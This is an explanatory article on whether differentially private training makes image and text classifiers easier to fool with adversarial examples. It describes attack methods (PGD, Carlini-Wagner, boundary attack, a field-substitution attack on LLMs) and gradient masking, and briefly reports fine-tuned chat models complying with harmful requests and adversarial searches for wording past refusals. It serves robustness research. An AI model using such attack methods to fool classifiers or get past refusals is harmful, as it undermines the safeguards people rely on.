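# Differentially private training and the adversarial robustness of the resulting models

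## What do differential privacy and adversarial robustness each guarantee?

Differentially private training produces a machine-learning model that reveals very little about any single record in its training data. An adversarially robust model still classifies an input correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause a mistake. Some applications need both properties. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) gives medical image analysis and video surveillance as examples. A hospital that trains a classifier on patients' scans has to protect the patients' privacy, and it may also have to worry about scans that someone has tampered with.

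Researchers long studied the two properties separately, and their results have conflicted since they began measuring them together. Several research groups found privately trained models easier to fool than ordinary ones, while others found them at least as robust once the training settings were well chosen. Private training also tends to reduce accuracy more for some groups of people or classes of images than for others, possibly for related reasons. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how the training and the attacks work, so the definitions need some care.

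### Differential privacy

The idea comes from the study of databases. Suppose M is an algorithm with some randomness in it, and D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is an entire training run and the outcome is the trained model. Because D and D′ can swap places, the inequality bounds how much more likely the presence or absence of one record can make any outcome. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy.

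If δ = 0, then at ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so a model that would come out of training 1% of the time without a given record can come out at most 2.7% of the time with it. An observer who starts at even odds on whether the record was in the data can reach at most 73% confidence by inspecting the model. At ε = 5 the factor is 148 and the limit on confidence is above 99%. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML* that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics and relax it to 10 or less in deep learning. The bound is a worst case that holds even against an observer who already knows every other record, so these larger values are not as weak as they look.

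The δ term allows a small additional probability beyond what the factor permits. In the worst case, each record has a chance δ of being exposed outright, and the expected number of exposures among n records is δn, so the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n. With 60,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁶, the expected number is 0.06.

Two consequences of the definition matter for training. Anything computed from a private output without going back to the data has the same privacy guarantee, a property called post-processing. Several private computations on the same data also remain private in combination, though their privacy budgets accumulate.

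### One step of private training

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes many thousands of small steps. Each step draws a random batch of examples, computes the average gradient of the loss (the direction of parameter change that raises the model's error fastest), and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. An unusual record may have a very large gradient, and nothing limits its effect on the batch average.

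*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) worked out a form of DP-SGD for neural networks. At each training step, the method limits each record's contribution and then adds noise to mask it.

1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example xᵢ in it.
2. Clip each gradient to length at most C, the clipping norm: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). A gradient already shorter than C stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
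3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, independently in every coordinate, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters against the result, scaled by the learning rate.

Differentially private training has to clip each example's gradient before summing them. Engineers also clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and then clipping the average is usually enough, but that would leave one record's share of the average unbounded. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still describes the same step with the same three settings, C, σ and the learning rate.

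Tursynbek and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with C = 1, σ = 1.3 and batches of 256. Clipping shortens a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.4 unchanged. The sum of 256 clipped gradients has length at most 256, which it reaches only if they all point the same way. The noise has standard deviation 1.3 in each coordinate, so with the number of parameters rounded to 400,000, its total length is about 1.3 × √400,000 ≈ 822. After division by 256, the averaged gradient has length at most 1 and the noise has length about 3.2.

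The noise is more than three times as long as the longest possible signal, but the network can still learn because the noise is spread across so many dimensions. Along any one direction, including that of the true gradient, the averaged noise has a standard deviation of only 1.3/256, or about 0.005. Nearly all of its length lies in directions unrelated to the current gradient. The noise is also drawn afresh at every step, so it partly cancels over time. Tursynbek and colleagues used 50 passes through the data, or roughly 11,700 steps. Over that many steps, the accumulated noise grows by a factor of about 108, the square root of the number of steps, whereas a gradient that kept its direction would add up 11,700-fold. Real gradients change direction, and their average is usually well short of length 1, so the gradient's advantage over the noise is smaller than these figures suggest. The parameters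 still accumulate a good deal of random displacement.

Adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most 1, while the noise along that example's own direction has a standard deviation of 1.3. An observer of a single step can therefore tell very little about whether the example was included. Each example also has only about a 0.4% chance of being used in a given step, which further strengthens privacy.

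Privacy accounting then adds up the leakage over all the steps. Abadi and colleagues introduced a much tighter method for doing this. In their example of 10,000 steps with σ = 4, batches of 1% of the data and δ = 10⁻⁵, the earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34 and theirs gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run. Tursynbek and colleagues report ε below 5 for δ = 10⁻⁶ in their own settings.

If the divisor in the last step depends on the data, as the actual or expected batch size does, one extra record slightly changes the scale of the noise in every coordinate, and a large network has many coordinates in which to detect the change. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true guarantee can then be weaker than the stated one. Its audits of four implementations on small datasets measured more leakage than the usual analysis allows. Dividing by a constant chosen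 independently of the data avoids the problem because it is only post-processing. Published experiments generally calculate ε using that older analysis.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible changes to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, even when they had been trained on a different training set.

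*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the two measures of the size of a change that matter most here. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation size, r, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

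A value of r is meaningful only with its norm, because the same number allows different changes under l∞ and l2. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. An l∞ limit of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.1, which gives an l2 length of 2.8. An l2 limit of 1 lets the attacker turn one black pixel fully white or shift every pixel by about 0.036. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human perception exactly.

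Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated perturbation size r. The two can differ greatly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with an l∞ perturbation of size 0.25.

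A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n pixels by r, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that every shift pushes the total in the same harmful direction. The total then moves by r·n·m, where m is the average absolute weight. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than r. At r = 0.1 and 784 pixels, the total moves by about 78 times the average absolute weight.

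Robust accuracy is meant to capture a model's performance against the worst change within the limit, but an attack may not find that change. When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. This bound can be very loose. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

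### Five ways to search for an adversarial example

Experiments on private models repeatedly use five attacks. Two limit the perturbation to a fixed size r and give a robust accuracy. The other three search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and give its size as a distance.

The fast gradient sign method, due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters) and shifts every pixel by r in whichever direction raises the loss:

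x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓL).

This is exact for logistic regression and only approximate for a deep network, whose gradient changes along the way.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step leaves the permitted region around the original input, the attacker moves back to the nearest point inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and it nearly always reached about the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became the standard test.

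DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the current point. For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) is the difference between two class scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The attacker uses this formula to step to the nearest boundary, linearizes again, and repeats until the label changes. On one MNIST network, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) found changes about a fifth the size of those that the fast gradient sign method needed. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

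The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for an adversarial example by minimizing the squared l2 size of the change to the input plus a constant c times a penalty. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) defines the penalty by comparing the network's raw score for the class the attacker wants with the highest raw score among the other classes. The penalty stops falling once the wanted class leads by a set margin. A binary search finds a suitable c. The attack is slower than the other gradient-based attacks but often stronger.

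The boundary attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a model's gradients are useless to the attacker. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) start from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may be pure random noise, and take random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image. They keep a step only if the label stays wrong. The attacker needs only the predicted label, but may need many thousands of queries. The resulting changes were slightly smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and somewhat larger on MNIST.

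### Two kinds of stability

Differential privacy and adversarial robustness both require that a small change make little difference, but they concern changes to different things. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses A(D) for the model that algorithm A produces from dataset D, and A(D)(x) for that model's answer on input x. In this notation, differential privacy limits the effect of a change to D, while adversarial robustness limits the effect of a change to x with the model held fixed.

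An attacker can also tamper with D by planting bad records in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Differential privacy gives some protection against this because it bounds the influence of every record, including planted ones. The 2026 work derives provable guarantees for DP-SGD against a limited number of added or removed records. To cover changes to the test input, it has to add separate noise when the model is used, a technique called randomized smoothing. The protection against poisoning weakens as the number of planted records grows. By the standard conversion that Ponomareva and colleagues give, a budget of ε = 2 for one record becomes ε = 40 for twenty. The attacks considered here all take place at test time, after training has ended.

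Differential privacy does not imply adversarial robustness. A classifier chosen without looking at any data is perfectly private (ε = 0 and δ = 0), whether or not it is robust. If it answers "3" to every image, it is robust but useless, because no perturbation can change its answer. But it could also be a convolutional network with random weights. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step will flip such a network's answer on a given input with probability at least 95%. The required change is on the order of the input's Euclidean length divided by the square root of its dimension. For an MNIST image, that would be about one twenty-eighth of its length, up to constants that the theorem leaves open. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover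 every network in use, but a single fragile network is enough to show that a perfectly private classifier need not be robust.

Useful private classifiers are no safer than these two examples, which nobody would want to use. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private training can come close to the accuracy of ordinary training, given enough data and computation. But ordinary training produces fragile models, and nothing in the privacy guarantee would remove that fragility.

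Adversarial robustness does not guarantee differential privacy either. A classifier could answer "yes" to every input if a particular patient's record was in the training data, and "no" to every input otherwise. Changing the input would never change its answer, but a single query would reveal whether the record was in the training data.

The definitions therefore don't determine how the two properties are related. If private training makes models more or less robust in practice, the effect must come from the particular parameters that DP-SGD reaches by clipping gradients and adding noise.

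## Do privately trained models fail sooner under attack?

In the first systematic test, privately trained models usually failed sooner under attack. In 2020, Tursynbek and colleagues trained a LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, on MNIST. They trained it once with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and once with DP-SGD (σ = 1.3, C = 1, ε below 5), then measured the robustness of both versions in several ways. Without an attack, the ordinary version classified 99.14% of the test images correctly and the private version 96.53%.

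### Attacks on handwritten digits

The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, widened the gap at every perturbation size they tried. The gap reached 15.4 points at an l∞ size of r = 0.12. PGD takes many smaller steps, and with 40 of them it produced a still larger gap at r = 0.1:

| l∞ perturbation size r | Ordinary model | Private model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 99.14% | 96.53% | 2.61 |
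| 0.1 | 80.44% | 60.89% | 19.55 |
| 0.2 | 10.15% | 4.36% | 5.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.23% | 0.77 |

At r = 0.1, stopping PGD after 30 steps left both versions only about 0.2 points more accurate, so the attack had almost stopped improving by then. PGD needed fewer steps to fool the private version.

The private model's lower starting accuracy accounts for some of the gap under attack, because robust accuracy counts an image as a failure even if the model misclassified it before the attack. One correction is to consider only the images that each model initially classified correctly. Assuming that the attack never corrects a mistake, PGD at r = 0.1 made the private model misclassify 37% of those images and the ordinary model 19%, so starting accuracy explains only a small part of the difference.

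The gap in percentage points is also an awkward measure because it must close as r grows and both accuracies approach zero. At r = 0.3 the gap is smaller than it was without an attack, but the ordinary model still classifies about four times as many images correctly as the private one. At intermediate values of r, where accuracy falls steeply, a modest difference in robustness can produce a very large gap.

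The difference between the two models looks smaller when measured by distance to the decision boundary. Tursynbek and colleagues estimated these distances with the linear formula that DeepFool uses at each step. The private model's average distance was about 15% shorter in the l∞ norm (0.131, against 0.154 for the ordinary model) and about 16% shorter in the l2 norm (1.654, against 1.965). These figures are reasonably consistent with the PGD results. The ordinary model lost 70 points of accuracy between r = 0.1 and r = 0.2. If the private model differed only in that every image was 15% easier to push over the boundary, linear interpolation between those two results would put it about 12 points behind at r = 0.1. Adding the original 2.6-point gap accounts for roughly 15 of the 20 points. This estimate is crude, but it shows how a 15% reduction in distance can show up as a large drop in accuracy.

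Neither correction can separate the effect of privacy from the effect of learning the task less well. A network that has learned less may leave its images closer to the boundary even if it was trained without privacy. An ordinary LeNet, stopped early at about 96.5% clean accuracy and attacked in the same way, would be a useful control, but the 2020 experiments did not include one. There is also only one figure for each setting, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

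The last measurement on clean digits was of curvature, which is how quickly the loss gradient changes with the input. For 100 random test images, the team computed the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels and compared its largest eigenvalues, which give the curvature in the most sharply curved directions. The largest was about 100 times greater for the private model. This agrees with the attack results, since DeepFool's inventors had found that more robust networks tend to have flatter decision boundaries. But the evidence is indirect, and the hundredfold difference in curvature accompanied a difference of only about 15% in distance.

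### Images that nobody attacked

MNIST-C is a version of the MNIST test set with 31 common corruptions, such as blur, rotation and fog. These corruptions are not designed to fool a particular model, so the results do not depend on how well an attack works. The ordinary model averaged 90.72% accuracy on the corrupted images and the private model 74.73%. The gap was 16 points, compared with 2.6 on clean images.

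Three corruptions account for much of this:

| Corruption | Ordinary model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 96.71% | 27.62% |
| Fog | 91.59% | 27.02% |
| Frost | 94.05% | 30.58% |
| Snow | 96.33% | 58.22% |
| Rotation | 92.77% | 84.34% |
| Speckle noise | 98.33% | 95.57% |
| JPEG compression | 99.09% | 96.52% |

Tursynbek and colleagues remark that brightness, fog and frost look alike. All three lighten the black background of a digit, and the private network seems to have depended heavily on it staying black. Without these three corruptions, the average gap between the private and ordinary models would be about 11 points, and the gap is below 7 points for about half of the 31 corruptions. Random grain affected the private model barely more than the ordinary one. This is plausible because random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out, whereas brightening shifts them all in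 the same direction and the effects can add up. The private model was therefore less robust on average, but how much less depended on the corruption.

### Varying the noise and the clipping

The team then changed the privacy settings and repeated the single-step attack. Raising either the noise multiplier σ or C, with the other fixed, made accuracy fall faster as the perturbation grew. But C controls both the clipping and the noise, so a larger C preserves more of each gradient and also adds more noise.

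To separate the two effects, the team held the noise constant and changed only the clipping. This reversed the earlier result, and networks with tighter clipping were less robust. This suggests that both noise and clipping reduce robustness, and that when C controls both, raising C harms robustness more through added noise than it helps through looser clipping.

Changing the clipping norm C does not cleanly separate the effects of clipping and noise. If the noise has a fixed standard deviation of 1.3 and C falls from 1 to 0.5, the noise multiplier σ, which is measured in units of C, rises from 1.3 to 2.6. The tightly clipped network is more private, but its gradients are also weaker relative to the noise, so its lower robustness may owe as much to noise as to clipping. Raising C with σ fixed also changes the size of the updates. If nearly every gradient is longer than C, doubling C doubles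 the whole update, just as doubling the learning rate would. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Zhang and Bu, 2022) later paired a much smaller C of 0.1 with learning rates as high as 4.

The corrupted images gave a similar ranking with smaller differences. Lowering σ from 1.3 to 0.7 raised the private model's average accuracy from 74.73% to 77.42%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the average to 73.52%. A slightly larger C of 1.2 gave 73.77%. Cutting the noise nearly in half recovered less than 3 points of the 16-point gap between the private and ordinary models. Either a fairly small amount of noise causes most of the loss or the clipping does, and a run with clipping but no noise would help show which.

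When C was very large, accuracy on MNIST unexpectedly levelled off once the single-step attack became strong. This plateau appeared at C = 3 and rose with still larger values, so the noisiest private networks appeared to withstand strong attacks better than the others. Tursynbek and colleagues suggested that noisy gradients help training escape from poor solutions, and they took the result as a sign that privacy and robustness need not conflict. Boenisch and colleagues later pointed out that these tests used only gradient-based attacks, so the result may reflect gradient masking, where such attacks fail although adversarial examples exist nearby.

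### Colour photographs

The same study also used CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much harder to classify than digits. The network had two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The team pretrained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, and then trained only the fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, with or without privacy. Any difference between the private and non-private versions therefore arose in the fully connected layers.

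With σ = 1 and C = 3, the private model reached 70.1% clean accuracy and the ordinary one 81.3%. The team thought this gap was too large to compare accuracy under attack informatively, so they reported only distances and curvature. The private model's average distance to the boundary was 11.2% shorter in both norms. Its largest eigenvalue was again higher, but some of the other eigenvalues were not.

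The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence than the MNIST results. The reported l∞ distances (0.268 and 0.238) are larger than the l2 distances (0.178 and 0.158), which is impossible because the largest change to any one pixel cannot exceed the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two labels are probably swapped, which would not affect the percentages. A more serious problem is that the averages include test images that the model already misclassifies. The formula gives these images a positive distance even though an attacker would not need to change them. This matters little when a model misclassifies 3% of images, but the private CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 30%.

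### Larger vision models

The LeNet had roughly 400,000 parameters, whereas many language models today have billions. Networks with ten or a hundred layers may respond differently to clipping and noise, but later researchers have cited the early experiments and done little to repeat them on larger models. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), which examines conflicts between pairs of desirable properties of AI systems, states that DP-SGD tends to make models less robust and cites the 2021 experiments of Boenisch and colleagues as empirical support.

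In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) trained private models at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and attacked them using PGD with r = 4/255 (about 0.016), apparently in the l∞ norm. The attack reduced a LeNet's accuracy on MNIST from 97% to 95%, a vision transformer's accuracy on MNIST from 93% to 78%, and a small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 3%.

They then added a plain border to each image and shrank the result to the original size, so the object took up less of the picture. With a padding ratio of 50%, the LeNet classified 95% of clean digits correctly but only 50% under attack. At 75% padding, the figures were 86% and 1%. The vision transformer did somewhat better, with 91% and 20% at the same padding. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness for these private models.

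None of these measurements includes an ordinary model for comparison, so they cannot show whether privacy made the attacks more effective. An ordinary network might also score close to zero on CIFAR-10. Shrinking a digit leaves any classifier fewer pixels to use, and that alone could explain the padding results.

### Language models

Researchers have hardly measured how adversarial attacks affect privately trained language models. Much of the work that attacks such models tries to recover their training data. For example, Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, tried to extract a secret code planted in the training text of GPT-2 models and to identify which records the models had seen. These attacks test privacy rather than robustness to altered inputs. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff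 in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that factual accuracy was lower after private training, but this is also different from robustness.

Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on large text models in *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*. They fine-tuned two models, each at nine privacy budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 50 and once without privacy. For the private versions, they trained all 435 million parameters of DeBERTa-V3-Large, a text classifier, with DP-SGD. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, they froze most of its parameters and privately trained small added matrices. The data were records from two tables, written out as short texts such as "age: 35 occupation: Sales". The two tasks were to predict whether a person in a census earned more than $50,000 a year and whether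 a hospital patient would die during the stay.

PGD and similar attacks make tiny numerical changes, which do not suit an occupation or a type of insurance. Sardar and colleagues therefore added an attack that replaces whole values:

1. Choose some fields that should have little bearing on the answer.
2. List replacement values that would be plausible given the rest of the record.
3. Query the model with each one and keep the replacement that most raises its confidence in the wrong answer.
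4. Continue to the next field until the answer flips or the attacker has made 500 queries.

An informed version of the attack began with the fields whose share of the model's attention had changed most under private training. Attention weights determine how much each part of a text contributes to a transformer's calculations. This version needed an average of 182 queries to flip a census prediction, compared with 356 for a version that chose fields at random. On the hospital records, the averages were 241 and 431. Sardar and colleagues report that private training moved attention away from the fields most relevant to the task, and that a larger shift was associated with greater vulnerability to attack.

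Unequal starting points are a bigger problem here than on MNIST. DeBERTa's clean accuracy on the census task was 87.5% without privacy, 84.2% at ε = 10, 81.2% at ε = 5 and 72.0% at ε = 1. About 76% of the people in the data earned $50,000 or less, so always predicting that outcome would be more accurate than using the most private model. The training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which can lower overall accuracy. As ε falls, the attention shift grows and the model gets worse at its task, so a correlation across privacy budgets cannot show which of the two makes the model easier to fool. Sardar and colleagues also compared individual records, which gives them thousands of observations instead of ten. However, the texts are lists of 14 or 18 fields, and attacks on ordinary prose or conversation could work differently.

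One experiment on a chatbot points the other way, although it did not involve adversarial inputs. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) includes a safety test of Mixtral-8x7B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, after fine-tuning on conversations that contained some cursing and harassment. The researchers sent each version of the model 100 harmful requests, repeated them with different safety instructions, and used another model to judge whether it had complied. With a short safety instruction, the original model complied with 1% of the requests, compared with 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. Without any safety instruction, the figures were 36% for the original model, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48% after private fine-tuning. The private model refused at most 2% of harmless requests, so it was not simply refusing everything.

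The researchers attribute the result to differential privacy limiting the influence of each unsafe conversation. Private fine-tuning may also have changed the original model less overall, leaving more of its earlier safety training intact. Either way, the requests were openly harmful, and the model had already learned to refuse them. An adversarial test would search for wording that gets past those refusals, and a private model that refuses more openly harmful requests may still be as vulnerable to such a search as an ordinary model.

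## Can a private model look robust only because the attack fails?

Tursynbek and colleagues interpreted the plateau in their noisiest private networks' accuracy as a gain in robustness. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues tested whether gradient masking caused the plateau instead.

The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applied it to defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. The paper tested defensive distillation, which shrinks a network's gradients around its training points. The fast gradient sign method failed against a distilled MNIST network when the attacker used that network's own gradients. It succeeded when the attacker altered the images using an ordinary substitute network's gradients, so the distilled network had adversarial examples that the first attack missed.

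### Useless gradients and how to detect them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of the problem:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some step of the computation has no derivative or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the model makes while classifying an input.
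- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to guide an attack.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

DP-SGD adds noise only during training, and the trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so stochastic gradients are not a concern here. The other two forms could arise by accident.

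Boenisch and colleagues took seven checks from Athalye and colleagues and from a later guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A model with sound gradients should have all of these properties:

1. Attacks with many steps succeed more often than single-step attacks.
2. White-box attacks, which use the model's parameters, succeed more often than black-box attacks, which can only query it.
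3. Attacks that use gradients succeed more often than attacks that do not.
4. An attack with no limit on the perturbation size always succeeds.
5. Taking more steps raises the success rate.
6. Allowing a larger perturbation raises the success rate.
7. Attacking the model directly works better than reusing adversarial examples from a similar substitute model.

Most of the checks assume that an attacker given more information, more steps or more room to change the image should never do worse, because the attacker could ignore the extra. For the fifth check, the success rate of any good attack stops rising once the attack has converged, so a plateau is a warning sign only if the attack still fails on some images at a perturbation size that ought to be large enough. On MNIST, an l∞ size of 0.5 is large enough for most images, because it lets an attacker turn any image solid grey. The model must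 give solid grey a single label, which will be wrong for about nine digits in ten.

A model can pass all seven checks and still mask its gradients, although failing one is good evidence of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. With an l∞ perturbation of 4/255, the defence appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, worse than with no defence. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking even in models that are differentiable throughout, as networks trained with DP-SGD usually are.

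### Where PGD levels off

Boenisch and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST: a version of LeNet and what they call the custom network, which had larger filters and a narrower dense layer. They trained each for 50 passes through the data, with batches of 250 and a learning rate of 0.05, close to the 2020 set-up. The noise multiplier σ ranged from 0 to 3 and the clipping norm C from 1 to 10. The runs with σ = 0 clip gradients but add no noise. They give no privacy, but they serve as a control that the 2020 experiments lacked.

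Each experiment used 1,000 test images that the model under attack classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. Boenisch and colleagues do not report the networks' clean accuracy or privacy budgets, though σ = 1.3 gave ε below 5 in the similar 2020 experiments.

The attacks were PGD in the l∞ norm, and the Carlini-Wagner attack and the gradient-free boundary attack, both in the l2 norm. With r = 0.3 and enough steps, PGD fooled the LeNet on every image, whatever the privacy settings. It did the same on the custom network in most settings. But at C = 10 with σ = 2 or σ = 3, its success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. If PGD were the only attack, these very noisy networks would seem to have gained some protection.

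The other two attacks gave the opposite result. In this table, the Carlini-Wagner distance is the l2 size of the change the attack needed, so a smaller number means a more fragile network. The boundary attack's success rate is measured at an l2 size of 1.

| Training | LeNet: Carlini-Wagner distance | LeNet: boundary attack | Custom: Carlini-Wagner distance | Custom: boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
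| Ordinary | 1.21 | 27.5% | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| σ = 0, C = 1 | 1.11 | 38.0% | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 38.5% | 1.37 | 21.6% |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 1.01 | 40.9% | 1.24 | 26.0% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 1.03 | 41.3% | 1.17 | 26.6% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 0.93 | 49.7% | 0.80 | 51.3% |
| σ = 0, C = 10 | 1.12 | 41.2% | 1.38 | 17.0% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 0.45 | 86.9% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.63 | 65.2% | 0.29 | 98.3% |
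| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.50 | 93.6% |

At σ = 2 and C = 10, the boundary attack fooled the custom network on 98.3% of images, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary version. The networks on which PGD levelled off were the easiest of all the custom networks to fool.

The Carlini-Wagner distances indicate that PGD missed adversarial examples within its own limit. The boundary attack's results alone could not show this, because the two attacks used different norms and an image could have an adversarial example within the boundary attack's limit but none within PGD's. A change with an l2 length of 0.29 cannot move any single pixel by more than 0.29, so it falls within PGD's l∞ limit of 0.3, which allows changes with an l2 length of up to 8.4. The distances are probably averages over the 1,000 images, in which case many images, though not necessarily all, had an adversarial example within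 PGD's limit that PGD did not find.

The LeNet also became very fragile, with a distance of only 0.15 at σ = 3 and C = 10, but PGD easily revealed this. Whether heavy noise hides a network's weakness therefore depends on the architecture. Boenisch and colleagues infer that masking probably explains the plateau that Tursynbek and colleagues found, but they did not test the original networks. A single-step attack is in any case weak evidence of robustness, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against relying on one.

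### Many zeros and a few very large gradients

To find out why PGD stalled, Boenisch and colleagues looked at the gradients at the first dense layer for a batch of test images. The gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 in the ordinary networks and from about −200 to 200 in the private custom networks, where they grew with C. Private networks also had more gradients that were exactly zero, and on the custom network the share of zeros also rose with C. The LeNet's gradients grew less, and its share of zeros hardly varied with the privacy settings.

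A rough calculation suggests that such gradients come from the noise added during training. At σ = 2 and C = 10, the noise moves each weight by about 0.004 per step (2 × 10 / 250, times the learning rate). Over 12,000 steps, these random moves add up to about 0.44 if nothing pulls the weight back. Weights in the custom network's first dense layer would normally start at around 0.06, so the noise alone could make them several times larger. Larger weights produce larger gradients, but they can also push some units permanently below zero, where the usual activation function is flat and passes back no gradient.

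Large weights could also stall PGD through the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends on the probabilities a network assigns to the classes. If one class's score exceeds the others by more than about 100, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. PGD then has no direction to move the image in. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this rounding by comparing raw scores, which may be why it succeeded where PGD did not. Boenisch and colleagues mention numerical instability only as a possible cause and did not test whether this rounding occurred. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a similar failure in a ResNet-20, a deeper image network. One multi-step attack using cross-entropy left 16% of images correctly classified even when it could change every pixel to any value.

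A large gradient also means that a small change to the input can change the output a great deal. The same heavy noise may therefore have made the custom network both easier to fool and harder to attack with PGD.

### Borrowed adversarial examples

For many pairs of networks, Boenisch and colleagues also computed adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the other. They used Carlini-Wagner examples and PGD examples with r = 0.3.

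Adversarial examples made on ordinary networks fooled private networks more often than examples made on private networks fooled ordinary ones. Examples from private networks with C = 1 or C = 3 fooled other private networks even more often. An attacker targeting a private model would therefore do better to train a private substitute, at least on a task like this one. PGD's changes to the images formed connected patches on the ordinary network but looked more like random speckle on the more private networks.

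Adversarial examples computed on other networks easily fooled the networks trained with a high C, but examples computed on the high-C networks transferred poorly. Gradient masking would produce both results, since an attack that follows useless gradients finds poor examples, while good examples from another network still work. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, a simpler explanation for the poor transfer is the size of the changes. The attack stops at the smallest change that fools its source network, and a change of length 0.45 is less likely to fool a second network than one of length 1.20. However, the PGD examples all had the same size limit and showed the same trends, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

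### Three networks chosen to provoke masking

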